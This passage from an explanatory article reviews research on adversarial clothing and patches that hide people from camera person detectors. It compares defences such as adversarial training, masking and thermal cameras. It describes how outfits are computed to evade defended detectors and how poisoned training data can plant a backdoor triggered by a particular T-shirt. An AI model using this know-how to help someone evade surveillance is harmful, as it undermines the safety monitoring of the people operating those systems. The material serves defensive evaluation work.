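| Ad-YOLO | 18.3% → 22.4% | 8.2% → 37.5% |
| NAPGuard | 52.2% → 73.2% | 50.2% → 70.9% |

The average gain on these two patterns was 29 percentage points. The team's headline figure of 15 points also includes five attack methods that were represented in the training data, where the defences had less room to improve. But Ad-YOLO gained only 4 points on the sweatshirt pattern, so even training on 94 kinds of patch did not prepare it for every new one.

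Computing so many patterns takes a long time. Lee, Na and colleagues (2025), in *IPG*, took 49 hours on one graphics card to compute a single patch against a YOLOv5 model. They also argue that patches computed in the usual way converge on similar weaknesses, which leaves blind spots in a detector trained on them. Their program optimises a patch on a small random sample of photographs, saves it, and continues with a new sample. It produced 25 patches in 113 hours, or about four and a half hours each. Their average attack success rate (ASR) was 60%, compared with 67% for the 49-hour patch, which seems a reasonable reduction in exchange for more varied patches.

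### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Developers can also compute new patterns while the detector is learning. Researchers call this adversarial training and write it as

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here x is a training photograph, y is the set of correct boxes and labels, and f_θ is the detector with weights θ. The loss L is high when the detector misses people or places boxes badly, and E is the average over the training photographs. The inner part is a search for the change δ to the photograph that raises the loss most, similar to a garment designer's search for a pattern. The outer part is a search for the weights that keep the loss low despite that change.

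The change δ must be limited, because an unlimited change could paint over the whole person and leave nothing to detect. Within that limit, the program keeps recomputing δ as the detector's weights change. Memorising one pattern therefore does little to help the detector, since the next pattern will be different.

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PBCAT*, a different team from the one behind UV-Attack, adapted this to physical patterns. PBCAT stands for patch-based composite adversarial training. It combines strong changes inside small patches with very faint noise over the entire image. One training step works as follows:

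1. The program takes a batch of photographs and gives each object a 50% chance of receiving a patch, at a random position inside its box. A fixed position would give away where the box is.
2. It runs the detector on the altered photographs. A single backward pass through the network then yields two gradients, one for the detector's weights and one for the pixels.
3. It shifts the weights in the direction that lowers the loss.
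4. It shifts the pixel changes in the direction that raises the loss.
5. It divides each patch into 64 small squares and keeps the 32 with the largest gradients, where changes affect the detector most.

If a pixel inside a patch has a brightness of 120 on a scale from 0 to 255, and brightening it would raise the loss, the program adds 8 levels for the patch and 4 for the noise. The pixel then has a brightness of 132 the next time the detector processes the photograph. A similar pixel outside the patch rises only to 124. The program repeats the step eight times on the same photographs. If the gradient keeps its direction and the pixel stays in a selected square, the patch part reaches its limit of 64 levels, the noise part remains at 4, and the pixel ends at 188. Over the same eight steps, the detector's weights change eight times to help it cope with the altered photographs.

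Older methods for image classifiers search for the best patch position by trial and error, which takes a lot of computation when each picture contains many objects. PBCAT computes the position, the pixel changes and the new weights in the same pass.

### Gains on unfamiliar clothing

The team trained Faster R-CNN on COCO and tested it on people with three known kinds of pattern. They computed new patterns against each version of the detector. All figures are average precision (AP) for people in digital tests.

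| Training | Photographs, no pattern | 2019 patch | Rendered figures, no pattern | 2022 repeating print | 2023 camouflage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 96.2% | 37.3% | 86.4% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Faint noise only | 95.9% | 56.1% | 92.5% | 30.5% | 39.6% |
| PBCAT | 95.4% | 77.6% | 92.5% | 60.2% | 56.4% |

The training included neither clothing pattern, so the detector had learned something more general than a particular print. About half of the gain on the repeating print came from the older method with faint noise alone, and PBCAT added another 30 points. The clothes still lowered AP considerably from the 92.5% measured without a pattern.

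Ordinary accuracy fell only slightly. On photographs without a pattern, AP was 0.8 points lower than with standard training and 0.5 points lower than with faint noise alone. The second comparison is fairer because those two detectors were trained similarly. On the rendered figures, AP without a pattern rose by 6 points.

Training with patches alone did not work. AP was 35.4% against the 2019 patch, slightly below standard training, and below 2% against both kinds of clothing. Larger patches did not solve the problem, and in a version with coarser squares, doubling the patch's width lowered AP against the repeating print from 50.8% to 24.6%. The researchers suspect that a large, strong patch destroys too much of the object for the detector to learn from the rest. Faint noise probably helps against clothing because it covers everything without hiding it.

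The benefit depended on the detector. FCOS, a one-stage model, reached 55.1% against the repeating print and 26.0% against the camouflage. DN-DETR, which uses a transformer, reached 16.8% against the print and 56.8% against the camouflage. A company therefore can't assume that a method developed on one detector will protect another equally well.

Training Faster R-CNN with PBCAT took 44 hours on eight graphics cards, compared with 34 hours for training against faint noise alone. A company could afford that, but would find it harder to get a suitable backbone, the part of the network that extracts visual features. PBCAT needs a backbone that has already gone through adversarial training on a very large image collection. Such backbones exist for common designs, but the team had none for YOLO's custom ones and left YOLO out. The researchers expect PBCAT to help YOLO detectors too, but they haven't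 tested it on them, and these are the detectors used in most garment tests.

Li, Zhu and colleagues also ran the retrained Faster R-CNN on four videos of people wearing printed versions of the two kinds of clothing, indoors and outdoors. It found the wearers in most frames, while the standard detector often missed them, but they give no detection rate for the videos. They consider digital tests sufficient because printing and filming usually weaken a pattern. This is plausible for the attack, but digital tests do not measure how printing and filming affect ordinary detection.

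### Masking suspicious regions

A company can also leave the detector unchanged and first run each image through a program that looks for regions resembling an adversarial pattern and blanks, blurs or repaints them. If the program removes a patch from someone's chest, the detector can still recognise the person by the head, arms and legs.

Some of these programs measure entropy, which is high where many different pixel values occur about equally often:

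H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of pixels in a small window that have the value i. A window on a plain blue wall has an entropy of 0 bits, while one with 16 equally common values has 4 bits. Zhang and colleagues describe how Jedi, one such defence, maps the entropy of the whole image, uses a neural network to complete the outline of the suspicious area, and fills the area in. LGS detects sharp differences between neighbouring pixels and smooths them. SAC uses a network trained to outline patches, then extends the outline to a complete shape.

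*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* compares defenses against patches pasted onto images and reports each one's average precision (AP) as a mean over eleven detectors. NutNet uses a generative network to find regions unlike those in ordinary photographs, and PAD uses a large segmentation model.

| Defence | AP for people | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7% | – |
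| SAC | 60.9% | 44 milliseconds |
| NutNet | 76.5% | 71 milliseconds |
| NAPGuard | 75.9% | 459 milliseconds |
| LGS | 71.6% | 832 milliseconds |
| PAD | 76.1% | about 30 seconds |

A camera that records 30 frames per second leaves 33 milliseconds to process each one. Even SAC was too slow to process every frame, although a camera could skip some. PAD is too slow for live video.

Locating a patch accurately does not guarantee that the detection will be restored. *Revisiting* reports that NAPGuard located patches best, but NutNet left the fewest successful attacks. PAD did well on pasted patches but worse than many other methods in photographs of printed ones, because it tended to mistake people for patches and remove them.

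That mistake matters most for ordinary people in clothes with busy patterns. In a digital test by Zhang and colleagues, Faster R-CNN had an AP of 88.5% on figures in random, non-adversarial patterns. When SAC processed the images first, AP fell to 48.5%. With LGS or Jedi, it stayed at about 89%, so this harm is avoidable. Full garments are also difficult because masking the whole pattern can remove most of the person.

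### What a camera can afford

Very few passers-by wear adversarial clothing, so a defence must do almost no harm to the detection of everyone else. Suppose 100,000 people pass a camera and ten of them wear an adversarial shirt. A perfect defence would recover at most those ten, and if it also made the detector miss one more ordinary person in every 10,000, it would lose about as many people as it gained. The 0.8-point fall in AP for PBCAT can't be converted directly into a number of missed people, but a fall of that size could easily mean more missed people than the shirts cause.

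The owner may still want the defence. A bank may care more about missing one person who has dressed to avoid its cameras than about missing ten passers-by, whereas for a people counter every miss should count equally. A company can make this choice only if it measures the two kinds of miss separately.

Small processors also limit which defences a detector can use. *PatchBlock* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2026) describes a masking program designed for such devices. It cuts the image into overlapping blocks and measures how strongly the pixel values in each block depend on those in neighbouring blocks. This dependence tends to be unusually high in adversarial patches. The program then removes detail from the abnormal blocks but keeps their main structure. It runs on the device's general processor while the graphics processor runs the detector. The team reports that the program recovered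 up to 77% of a model's accuracy under a patch attack, but this was tested on image classifiers rather than person detectors.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues count adversarial training among the defences that are too demanding for small devices, while Lee and colleagues consider it the most efficient kind. They are considering different computing demands. Training requires a lot of computation, but it takes place on the company's computers, and a retrained detector of the same design runs on the camera as fast as before. Masking doesn't require retraining the detector, but it adds computation for every image.

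However, a small detector may gain less from adversarial training because it has fewer weights for learning to recognize both people in ordinary clothes and people in adversarial patterns. Li, Zhu and colleagues suspect that limited capacity was one reason why training with large patches failed, and the models they trained are much larger than the smallest YOLO versions.

A retrained detector also has no effect until it is deployed. If detection runs on a central server, one update may be enough. If it runs inside each camera, the company has to adapt the new model to every type of device, check that it still works in ordinary scenes, and install it on cameras that may be old or rarely online. Two days of training are probably a small part of the total time, and designers of adversarial clothing can compute new patterns during the update.

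All the retraining described here is research on publicly available detectors, and none of these studies documents a camera maker retraining its product on adversarial clothing. The closest link to a camera maker is that two of PBCAT's developers work for Huawei, which has sold surveillance cameras, but their paper does not mention use in a product. Bill Swearingen keeps his best noRecognition patterns secret to guard against such retraining, but his precaution does not show that it happens.

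### Training data from outside

A company needs photographs of many garments, wearers and places, so it has reason to accept them from contractors or the public, some of whom may want the detector to fail. Ma, Abuadbba and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Cloaking Backdoor Attacks on Object Detector in Real-World*, showed that tampering with the training data can make a detector overlook people in one particular T-shirt. The shirt was an ordinary one from an online shop, and its print needed no optimisation because the weakness was in the detector's training.

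The manipulated images made up only about 3% of the training data. In most of the test videos, three one-stage detectors, including YOLOv3 and YOLOv4, missed the wearer in all or nearly all frames. Faster R-CNN was much more resistant, with an average attack success rate of 14%, unless the attacker also controlled the training process.

Ordinary testing would not have revealed the problem, because a tester would have to film somebody in exactly the right shirt to notice it. YOLOv3's mean average precision on standard photographs was 86.19% with clean data and 86.14% with manipulated data. The detector also still found people wearing the same style of shirt in other colours.

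Starting from a detector that someone else trained carries a similar risk. When Ma and colleagues further trained a manipulated model to recognise two new kinds of object, it still missed the wearer in 78% of frames on average. A company can reduce the risk by recording where each image and model came from and by having its own staff check the labels, especially in pictures where a visible person has no box. Checking labels takes a lot of work because a single street photograph can contain dozens of people.

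## Do repaired detectors hold when they are tested again?

After repairing its detector, a company still needs to know whether someone can design a new garment that beats it. Zhang and colleagues tried this on nine published defences with one outfit, a printed shirt and trousers. The outfit hid its wearers from an undefended Faster R-CNN in 96% of frames, and from each of the nine defended versions in at least 65%.

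Five of the defences (LGS, SAC, Jedi, NAPGuard and IDBD) clean up the image before the detector processes it. IDBD looks for regions with high entropy and sharp differences between pixels. FNC and APE work inside the detector and limit unusually strong features, which adversarial patches tend to produce. UDF adds a specially trained frame to each image. The remaining defence is a detector adversarially trained with faint noise.

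### A larger patch

Zhang and colleagues first tested one defence, FNC, against carried patches like those of Thys and colleagues, pasted into the Inria photographs. Each side of the usual patch is one fifth as long as the diagonal of the box around the person, so the patch covers about 12% of a box that is 2.5 times as high as it is wide. The team enlarged the patch in steps to 1.5 times its usual width, or about 26% of such a box. They kept the number of pixels in the pattern the same, so the larger patches contained no extra detail.

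With patches of the usual size, the undefended detector had an average precision (AP) of 37.3%, and FNC raised this to at least 53% for every patch the team tried. FNC also kept AP above 60% with enlarged patches computed against the undefended detector. But when the team computed the patches against the FNC-defended detector, AP fell quickly as the patch grew. At 1.5 times the usual width, FNC no longer made a significant difference.

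The paper's abstract makes a stronger claim, that simply enlarging the patch could make "these defense methods" fail. But the experiment covers only one defence, FNC, and the larger patch defeated it only when the team had also computed a new pattern with FNC in place.

Larger patches also work better against undefended detectors, including YOLO, which Zhang and colleagues did not test. In digital tests reported in *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026), patches that could grow as needed succeeded against a YOLO model in roughly 43% to 50% of cases by the time they were 80 pixels wide, and in 65% to 70% at 160 pixels.

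### One outfit against nine defences

Clothes can cover most of a person without looking odd, whereas a board wider than the body would be awkward to carry. Zhang and colleagues therefore computed patterns for a whole outfit on a three-dimensional figure. In the digital test, these patterns lowered AP to below 6% for every defended Faster R-CNN. Two of the defences, adversarial training and FNC, had resisted a pattern computed against the undefended detector, so the team had to compute a new one for them. AP was below 7% under every defence for FCOS, a one-stage detector.

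The team then had four outfits made, one computed against the undefended detector, one against the adversarially trained detector, one against FNC, and one against all three together. A camera filmed two actors, 178 and 188 centimetres tall, as they turned in circles. In the main comparison, they were 4 metres from the camera. The attack succeeded in a frame if Faster R-CNN drew no "person" box with both a confidence score and an IoU above 0.5. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) for each outfit.

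| Defence | Outfit computed against undefended detector | Against adversarial training | Against FNC | Against all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 68% | 78% | 96% |
| Adversarial training | 5% | 77% | 8% | 65% |
| FNC | 95% | 47% | 99% | 98% |
| LGS | 28% | 79% | 13% | 83% |
| IDBD | 25% | 51% | 56% | 70% |
| SAC | 96% | 68% | 78% | 96% |
| APE | 92% | 66% | 75% | 95% |
| UDF | 73% | 71% | 34% | 81% |
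| Jedi | 79% | 84% | 97% | 88% |
| NAPGuard | 96% | 68% | 78% | 96% |

Adversarial training did best against the outfit in the last column, with an ASR of 64.84%, but its lead over IDBD is small. All the percentages in the physical test are multiples of 1/128, so they probably come from 128 frames, 64 of each actor. If so, the detector missed the wearer in 83 frames with adversarial training and 89 with IDBD.

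IDBD's worst result in the table is 70%, which is better than the 77% for adversarial training. But this comparison is unfair to adversarial training, because the team computed an outfit specifically against it but not against IDBD. An outfit computed against IDBD might well score higher than 70%.

SAC and NAPGuard score exactly the same as the undefended detector for all four outfits. They probably didn't recognise the printed clothes as adversarial patches, or did so too rarely to change any result.

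The simulation poorly predicted how well some defences worked on cloth. LGS seemed useless against the digital outfit computed for the undefended detector, where the detector's AP was only 0.87%, but it reduced the printed version's ASR from 96% to 28%. Jedi ranked first of the nine defences in the digital test of the outfit computed against all three detectors, but fifth when actors wore that outfit.

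### What the 96% and 65% leave out

Zhang and colleagues did not test any version of YOLO, and they tested only Faster R-CNN on the videos of actors. The digital test included figures in random patterns for comparison, but the actors in the physical test did not wear a control garment.

The IoU limit of 0.5 may also overstate the outfit's success. Against Faster R-CNN, the 2022 repeating print lost nearly all of its success when a loosely placed box counted as a detection. Zhang and colleagues don't report results for their outfit under a looser limit, so some of the 96% could be frames in which the detector found the person but drew a poor box.

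Averaged over all viewing angles, the ASR fell with distance for every defence except adversarial training and Jedi, but it stayed above 20% throughout. The 65% minimum therefore applies to the main comparison, not to every distance. The researchers suggest that the adversarially trained detector did not benefit from distance because it is worse at finding small figures. From directly in front, the outfit had an ASR above 80% against every defence.

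PBCAT is also not among the nine defences. Its developers tested it on only two kinds of clothing, the 2022 print and the 2023 camouflage. Zhang and colleagues let their program choose the colour of every pixel freely, which gives it more ways to find a weakness. These results don't show how well PBCAT would work against such an outfit.

### Why a defence can look robust in its own paper

A defence built for small patches relies on the patch having a clear outline, looking different from the rest of the picture, and leaving enough of the person visible for the detector to recognise once the patch is removed. If developers test the defence on more small patches, these assumptions hold in every test image and the score is high. An outfit breaks all three, since its edges are the edges of the body and removing it leaves little of the person visible.

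*Segment and Complete*, the paper that introduced SAC, reports strong results even against adaptive attacks and patches of unfamiliar shapes. It also gives a mathematical guarantee that SAC removes the whole patch if SAC's first estimate of the outline is close enough to the true one. That condition is hard to meet with clothes, and the guarantee does not apply if SAC doesn't detect the pattern at all.

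A defence can also do well because the attacks in the test are old. Attackers compute an adaptive attack after the defence is complete, using knowledge of how it works. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) adds that if the developers change the defence after testing it, the next attack must account for the change. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) explains that researchers tuned existing attacks to existing defences, so these attacks may fail against a new defence because of errors that an attacker could correct. A defence must resist existing attacks, but a test limited to them is "of very limited utility".

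LGS, for example, smooths sharp differences between pixels, so a designer who knows this can tell the program to prefer smoother patterns. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* reports that this bypasses LGS more easily than it bypasses some other defences, a problem that a test on older patterns would have missed.

Developers who do test against an adaptive attack may use a weak one. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences, even though the developers had tested all of them with adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen, and the researchers conclude that adaptive attacks need careful tuning to each defence. These defences targeted adversarial examples in general, not clothing, but SAC's history is similar. Its developers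 reported that it was robust to strong adaptive attacks, while *Revisiting* found it easy to bypass.

*Revisiting* also found that some defences held up. PAD was largely unaffected by an adaptive attack, partly, the researchers think, because it is hard to compute useful gradients through its large segmentation model. This may be less protection than it seems, because effective patterns can still exist when an attacker can't use gradients to find them, and some search methods don't need gradients. Bill Swearingen's reinforcement-learning search, for example, needs only the detector's output.

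Jedi seems to resist adaptive patches because it looks for high entropy, which effective patches appear to need. A designer who lowers a patch's entropy to escape Jedi therefore also weakens the patch. Yet Jedi failed in 88% of frames against an outfit that Zhang and colleagues had not designed to evade it.

### Whoever moves last

In the adversarial training results, whichever side adapted last had the advantage. Clothes designed to fool the undefended detector hid the wearer from it in 96% of frames, but from the adversarially trained detector in only 5%. When the team designed a new outfit against the retrained detector, the attack success rate rose to 77%.

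The new outfit was less effective against the undefended detector, at 68%, so someone who does not know whether a camera has been updated would have to choose which detector to prepare for. The outfit computed against all three detectors mostly avoids this choice, with 96% on the undefended detector and 65% on the retrained one. It also did well against the seven defences that the team had not used to compute it, so a designer may not need to know exactly which defence a camera uses.

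Zhang and colleagues needed detectors to design the outfit, and they had the adversarially trained one, including its weights. A camera company would normally keep its detector private. If the company trained on other images or used a different network, the outfit would have to fool a detector it was not designed against, which they did not test. Their 77% is a good measure of the defence's weakness, but it is probably higher than someone without access to a private detector could achieve against it.

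### Adding a thermal camera

A camera owner can add a thermal camera, which hardly registers printed colours, instead of retraining the detector. The coat with insulating squares showed that clothing can be designed to fool thermal cameras too, but the wearer must fool both sensors if the system combines them.

*Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* describes such a test against four kinds of system. Early-fusion detectors combine the visible and thermal images themselves, mid-fusion detectors combine features extracted from the images, and late-fusion detectors combine the predictions. The fourth system uses a separate YOLOv11 detector for each camera.

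The team filmed five volunteers in groups of two to four, indoors and outdoors, from morning to nightfall, from all sides and at distances of 2 to 15 metres. The volunteers wore the adversarial clothes, clothes with a random visible and thermal pattern, or ordinary clothes, or held a patch from an earlier study. The 116 videos yielded 5,220 pairs of visible and thermal images. A detection counted only if its confidence score was at least 0.6 and its IoU was at least 0.5.

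| Detector | Ordinary clothes | Random pattern | Earlier patch | Adversarial clothes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early fusion | 15.2% | 15.6% | 33.4% | 73.5% |
| Mid fusion | 19.6% | 21.5% | 33.3% | 76.5% |
| Late fusion | 15.3% | 15.3% | 27.6% | 79.2% |
| YOLOv11, visible | 9.4% | 8.8% | 21.0% | 61.2% |
| YOLOv11, thermal | 11.6% | 9.7% | 22.2% | 64.4% |

The detectors missed an average of 71.0% of people in the adversarial clothes in the physical test, compared with 99.6% in the digital test. The loss of effectiveness was larger than the difference between these figures, because the detectors also missed about 14% of people in plain clothes in the physical test and almost none in the digital test. Subtracting these baselines leaves the adversarial clothes with an advantage of about 99 percentage points in the digital test and 57 in the physical test.

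The random pattern did no better than ordinary clothes, so the computed design accounts for nearly all of the 57 points. The test is stronger evidence than most garment tests because it included these controls, varied the distances and used a recent YOLO version. However, the 5,220 images came from 116 videos of five people, so there are far fewer independent observations than images.

The two separate YOLOv11 detectors would be harder to evade than either score suggests if the owner set the system to raise an alarm whenever either one found a person, because both would have to miss the wearer at the same moment. Based on the table's figures, this could happen in 26% to 61% of image pairs, or about 39% if the two detectors' errors were independent.

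Transfer also depended on the design of the system. In digital tests, clothes computed against any one of the three fusion detectors had an ASR of 1% or less on the pair of YOLOv11 detectors. A pattern computed against all four systems had an ASR of at least 96% on each of them, and between 76% and 99% on four other systems not used to compute it. An attacker may therefore be able to prepare for an unknown combined system, but these figures come from digital tests, and the earlier physical test showed that ASR can drop substantially in real conditions.

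The team also tried eight defences, including adversarial training, PAD, NAPGuard and Jedi, and reported an ASR of at least 70% against each. These results are presumably from digital tests, because in the physical test the clothes scored below 70% on both YOLOv11 detectors even with no defence.

### A pattern that appears when heated

*Thermally Activated Dual-Modal Adversarial Clothing against AI Surveillance Systems* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests a T-shirt that looks plain black until the wearer switches on a heating element. The heat makes a coloured pattern appear on the shirt and forms another pattern in the thermal image. The paper reports an adversarial success rate above 80% in real surveillance environments.

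The team filmed people in a room, a lift, a shopping mall and a street with a camera that records both visible and infrared video. In the published pictures, the detectors miss the person in the adversarial clothing but detect the people nearby, even in the crowded mall. These settings are more realistic than a laboratory, but the researchers used their own camera and detectors, so the trial is weak evidence of how the clothing would perform against the systems that malls and police forces use.

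For the physical test, Long and colleagues give pictures and videos but do not break down the 80% by place, person or detector. Their digital results are more detailed. The ASR was between 80% and 89% on infrared photographs from one collection, and between 38% and 54%, depending on the detector, on visible photographs from the Inria collection. It would be surprising if the printed pattern did much better in visible light than the digital one. But the physical test may have been easier, since the team made shirts from the ten patterns with the best digital scores, and the patch on a shirt may have covered more of the body.

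The shirt could provide an unusually good control because the same person can stand in the same place with the pattern off and then on, and nothing else has to change. In one such comparison, the detectors' confidence fell from about 0.85 to below 0.4 in both kinds of image. That is a miss at the team's threshold of 0.5, but a score between 0.25 and 0.4 would still produce a box at the Ultralytics default of 0.25. A series of these comparisons, with detection rates for the pattern off and on, would be better evidence than pictures of other passers-by.

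The researchers found that the shirt worked within about 35 degrees of the front and up to 30 metres away. Beyond that, only the infrared pattern still worked. The shirt takes up to 50 seconds to activate. A person walking at a normal speed of 1.4 metres per second covers 70 metres in that time, so they would have to know about a camera well before they came within its range. The pattern starts to appear at around 30 °C, so tests should include hot days, when it might show without being switched on.

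### The defenders' advantages

A wearer can't choose which cameras to walk past, even if the garment's designer chose which detector to attack. Zhou and colleagues' outfit went undetected in 19 of 48 short videos. If results at different cameras were independent, a wearer with that success rate would pass five cameras undetected about 1% of the time. The true figure could be higher if the five cameras were identical, because a pattern that evades one is likely to evade the others.

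Designers are making progress on this problem. In another test, Zhou and colleagues tracked the detector's confidence over a 327-frame walk, apparently in simulation. The confidence stayed near zero throughout for their pattern but rose and fell repeatedly for the older ones.

Software that stores earlier detections makes it even harder for the wearer to avoid being detected. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) describes commercial driving systems that keep a detected sign in memory until the car has passed it. A sign stays hidden from such a system only if the detector misses it in every frame before the car reaches it, whereas a false sign may need to be detected only briefly. Some published attacks worked every time on particular commercial functions, but the overall success rate was much lower than expected.

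A surveillance system could do something similar with people by keeping a track open after the detector loses someone. The comparison is limited because people, unlike signs, move around, and most trackers drop a track after a while. Tracking also introduces new weaknesses. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* describes printed patches that make a tracker confuse one person with another.

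The same survey recommends combining several partial defences. A hardened detector would reduce ordinary misses, a tracker would flag paths that break off suddenly, and disagreement between a visible and a thermal camera would itself serve as a warning. Few garment tests measure success against such a combination. Even the visible-thermal study scored each pair of images separately, so it does not show whether a tracker would have recovered the volunteers between misses.

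A human guard is another safeguard, because the prints that fool detectors tend to be conspicuous. Hackaday's *Wear Your Way Out Of AI Surveilance* (2026) says that the wearer of Simon Weckert's shirt "sticks out like the proverbial sore thumb". This helps only if somebody is watching, and where the detector determines which video a guard sees, a miss may keep the wearer off the screen. The heated T-shirt also looks ordinary until its wearer activates it.

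Hackaday also wonders how long Weckert's shirt will remain effective as detectors improve. A company can update the software on thousands of cameras, but nobody can update a shirt after it is sold. Governments could also respond if the clothes worked reliably. Nick Tidball, co-founder of the clothing brand Vollebak, expects governments might ban them, according to The Week's *Adversarial clothing could be the new trend*.

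These advantages only help if the owner uses them. Many cameras run the same software for years, without a thermal sensor or anyone watching the screen. The designer can take as long as necessary to compute a pattern against such a camera, because its detector won't be updated in response. The designer is in a much weaker position against a company that retrains its detector regularly and keeps it private, particularly if one detection is enough to alert a guard.
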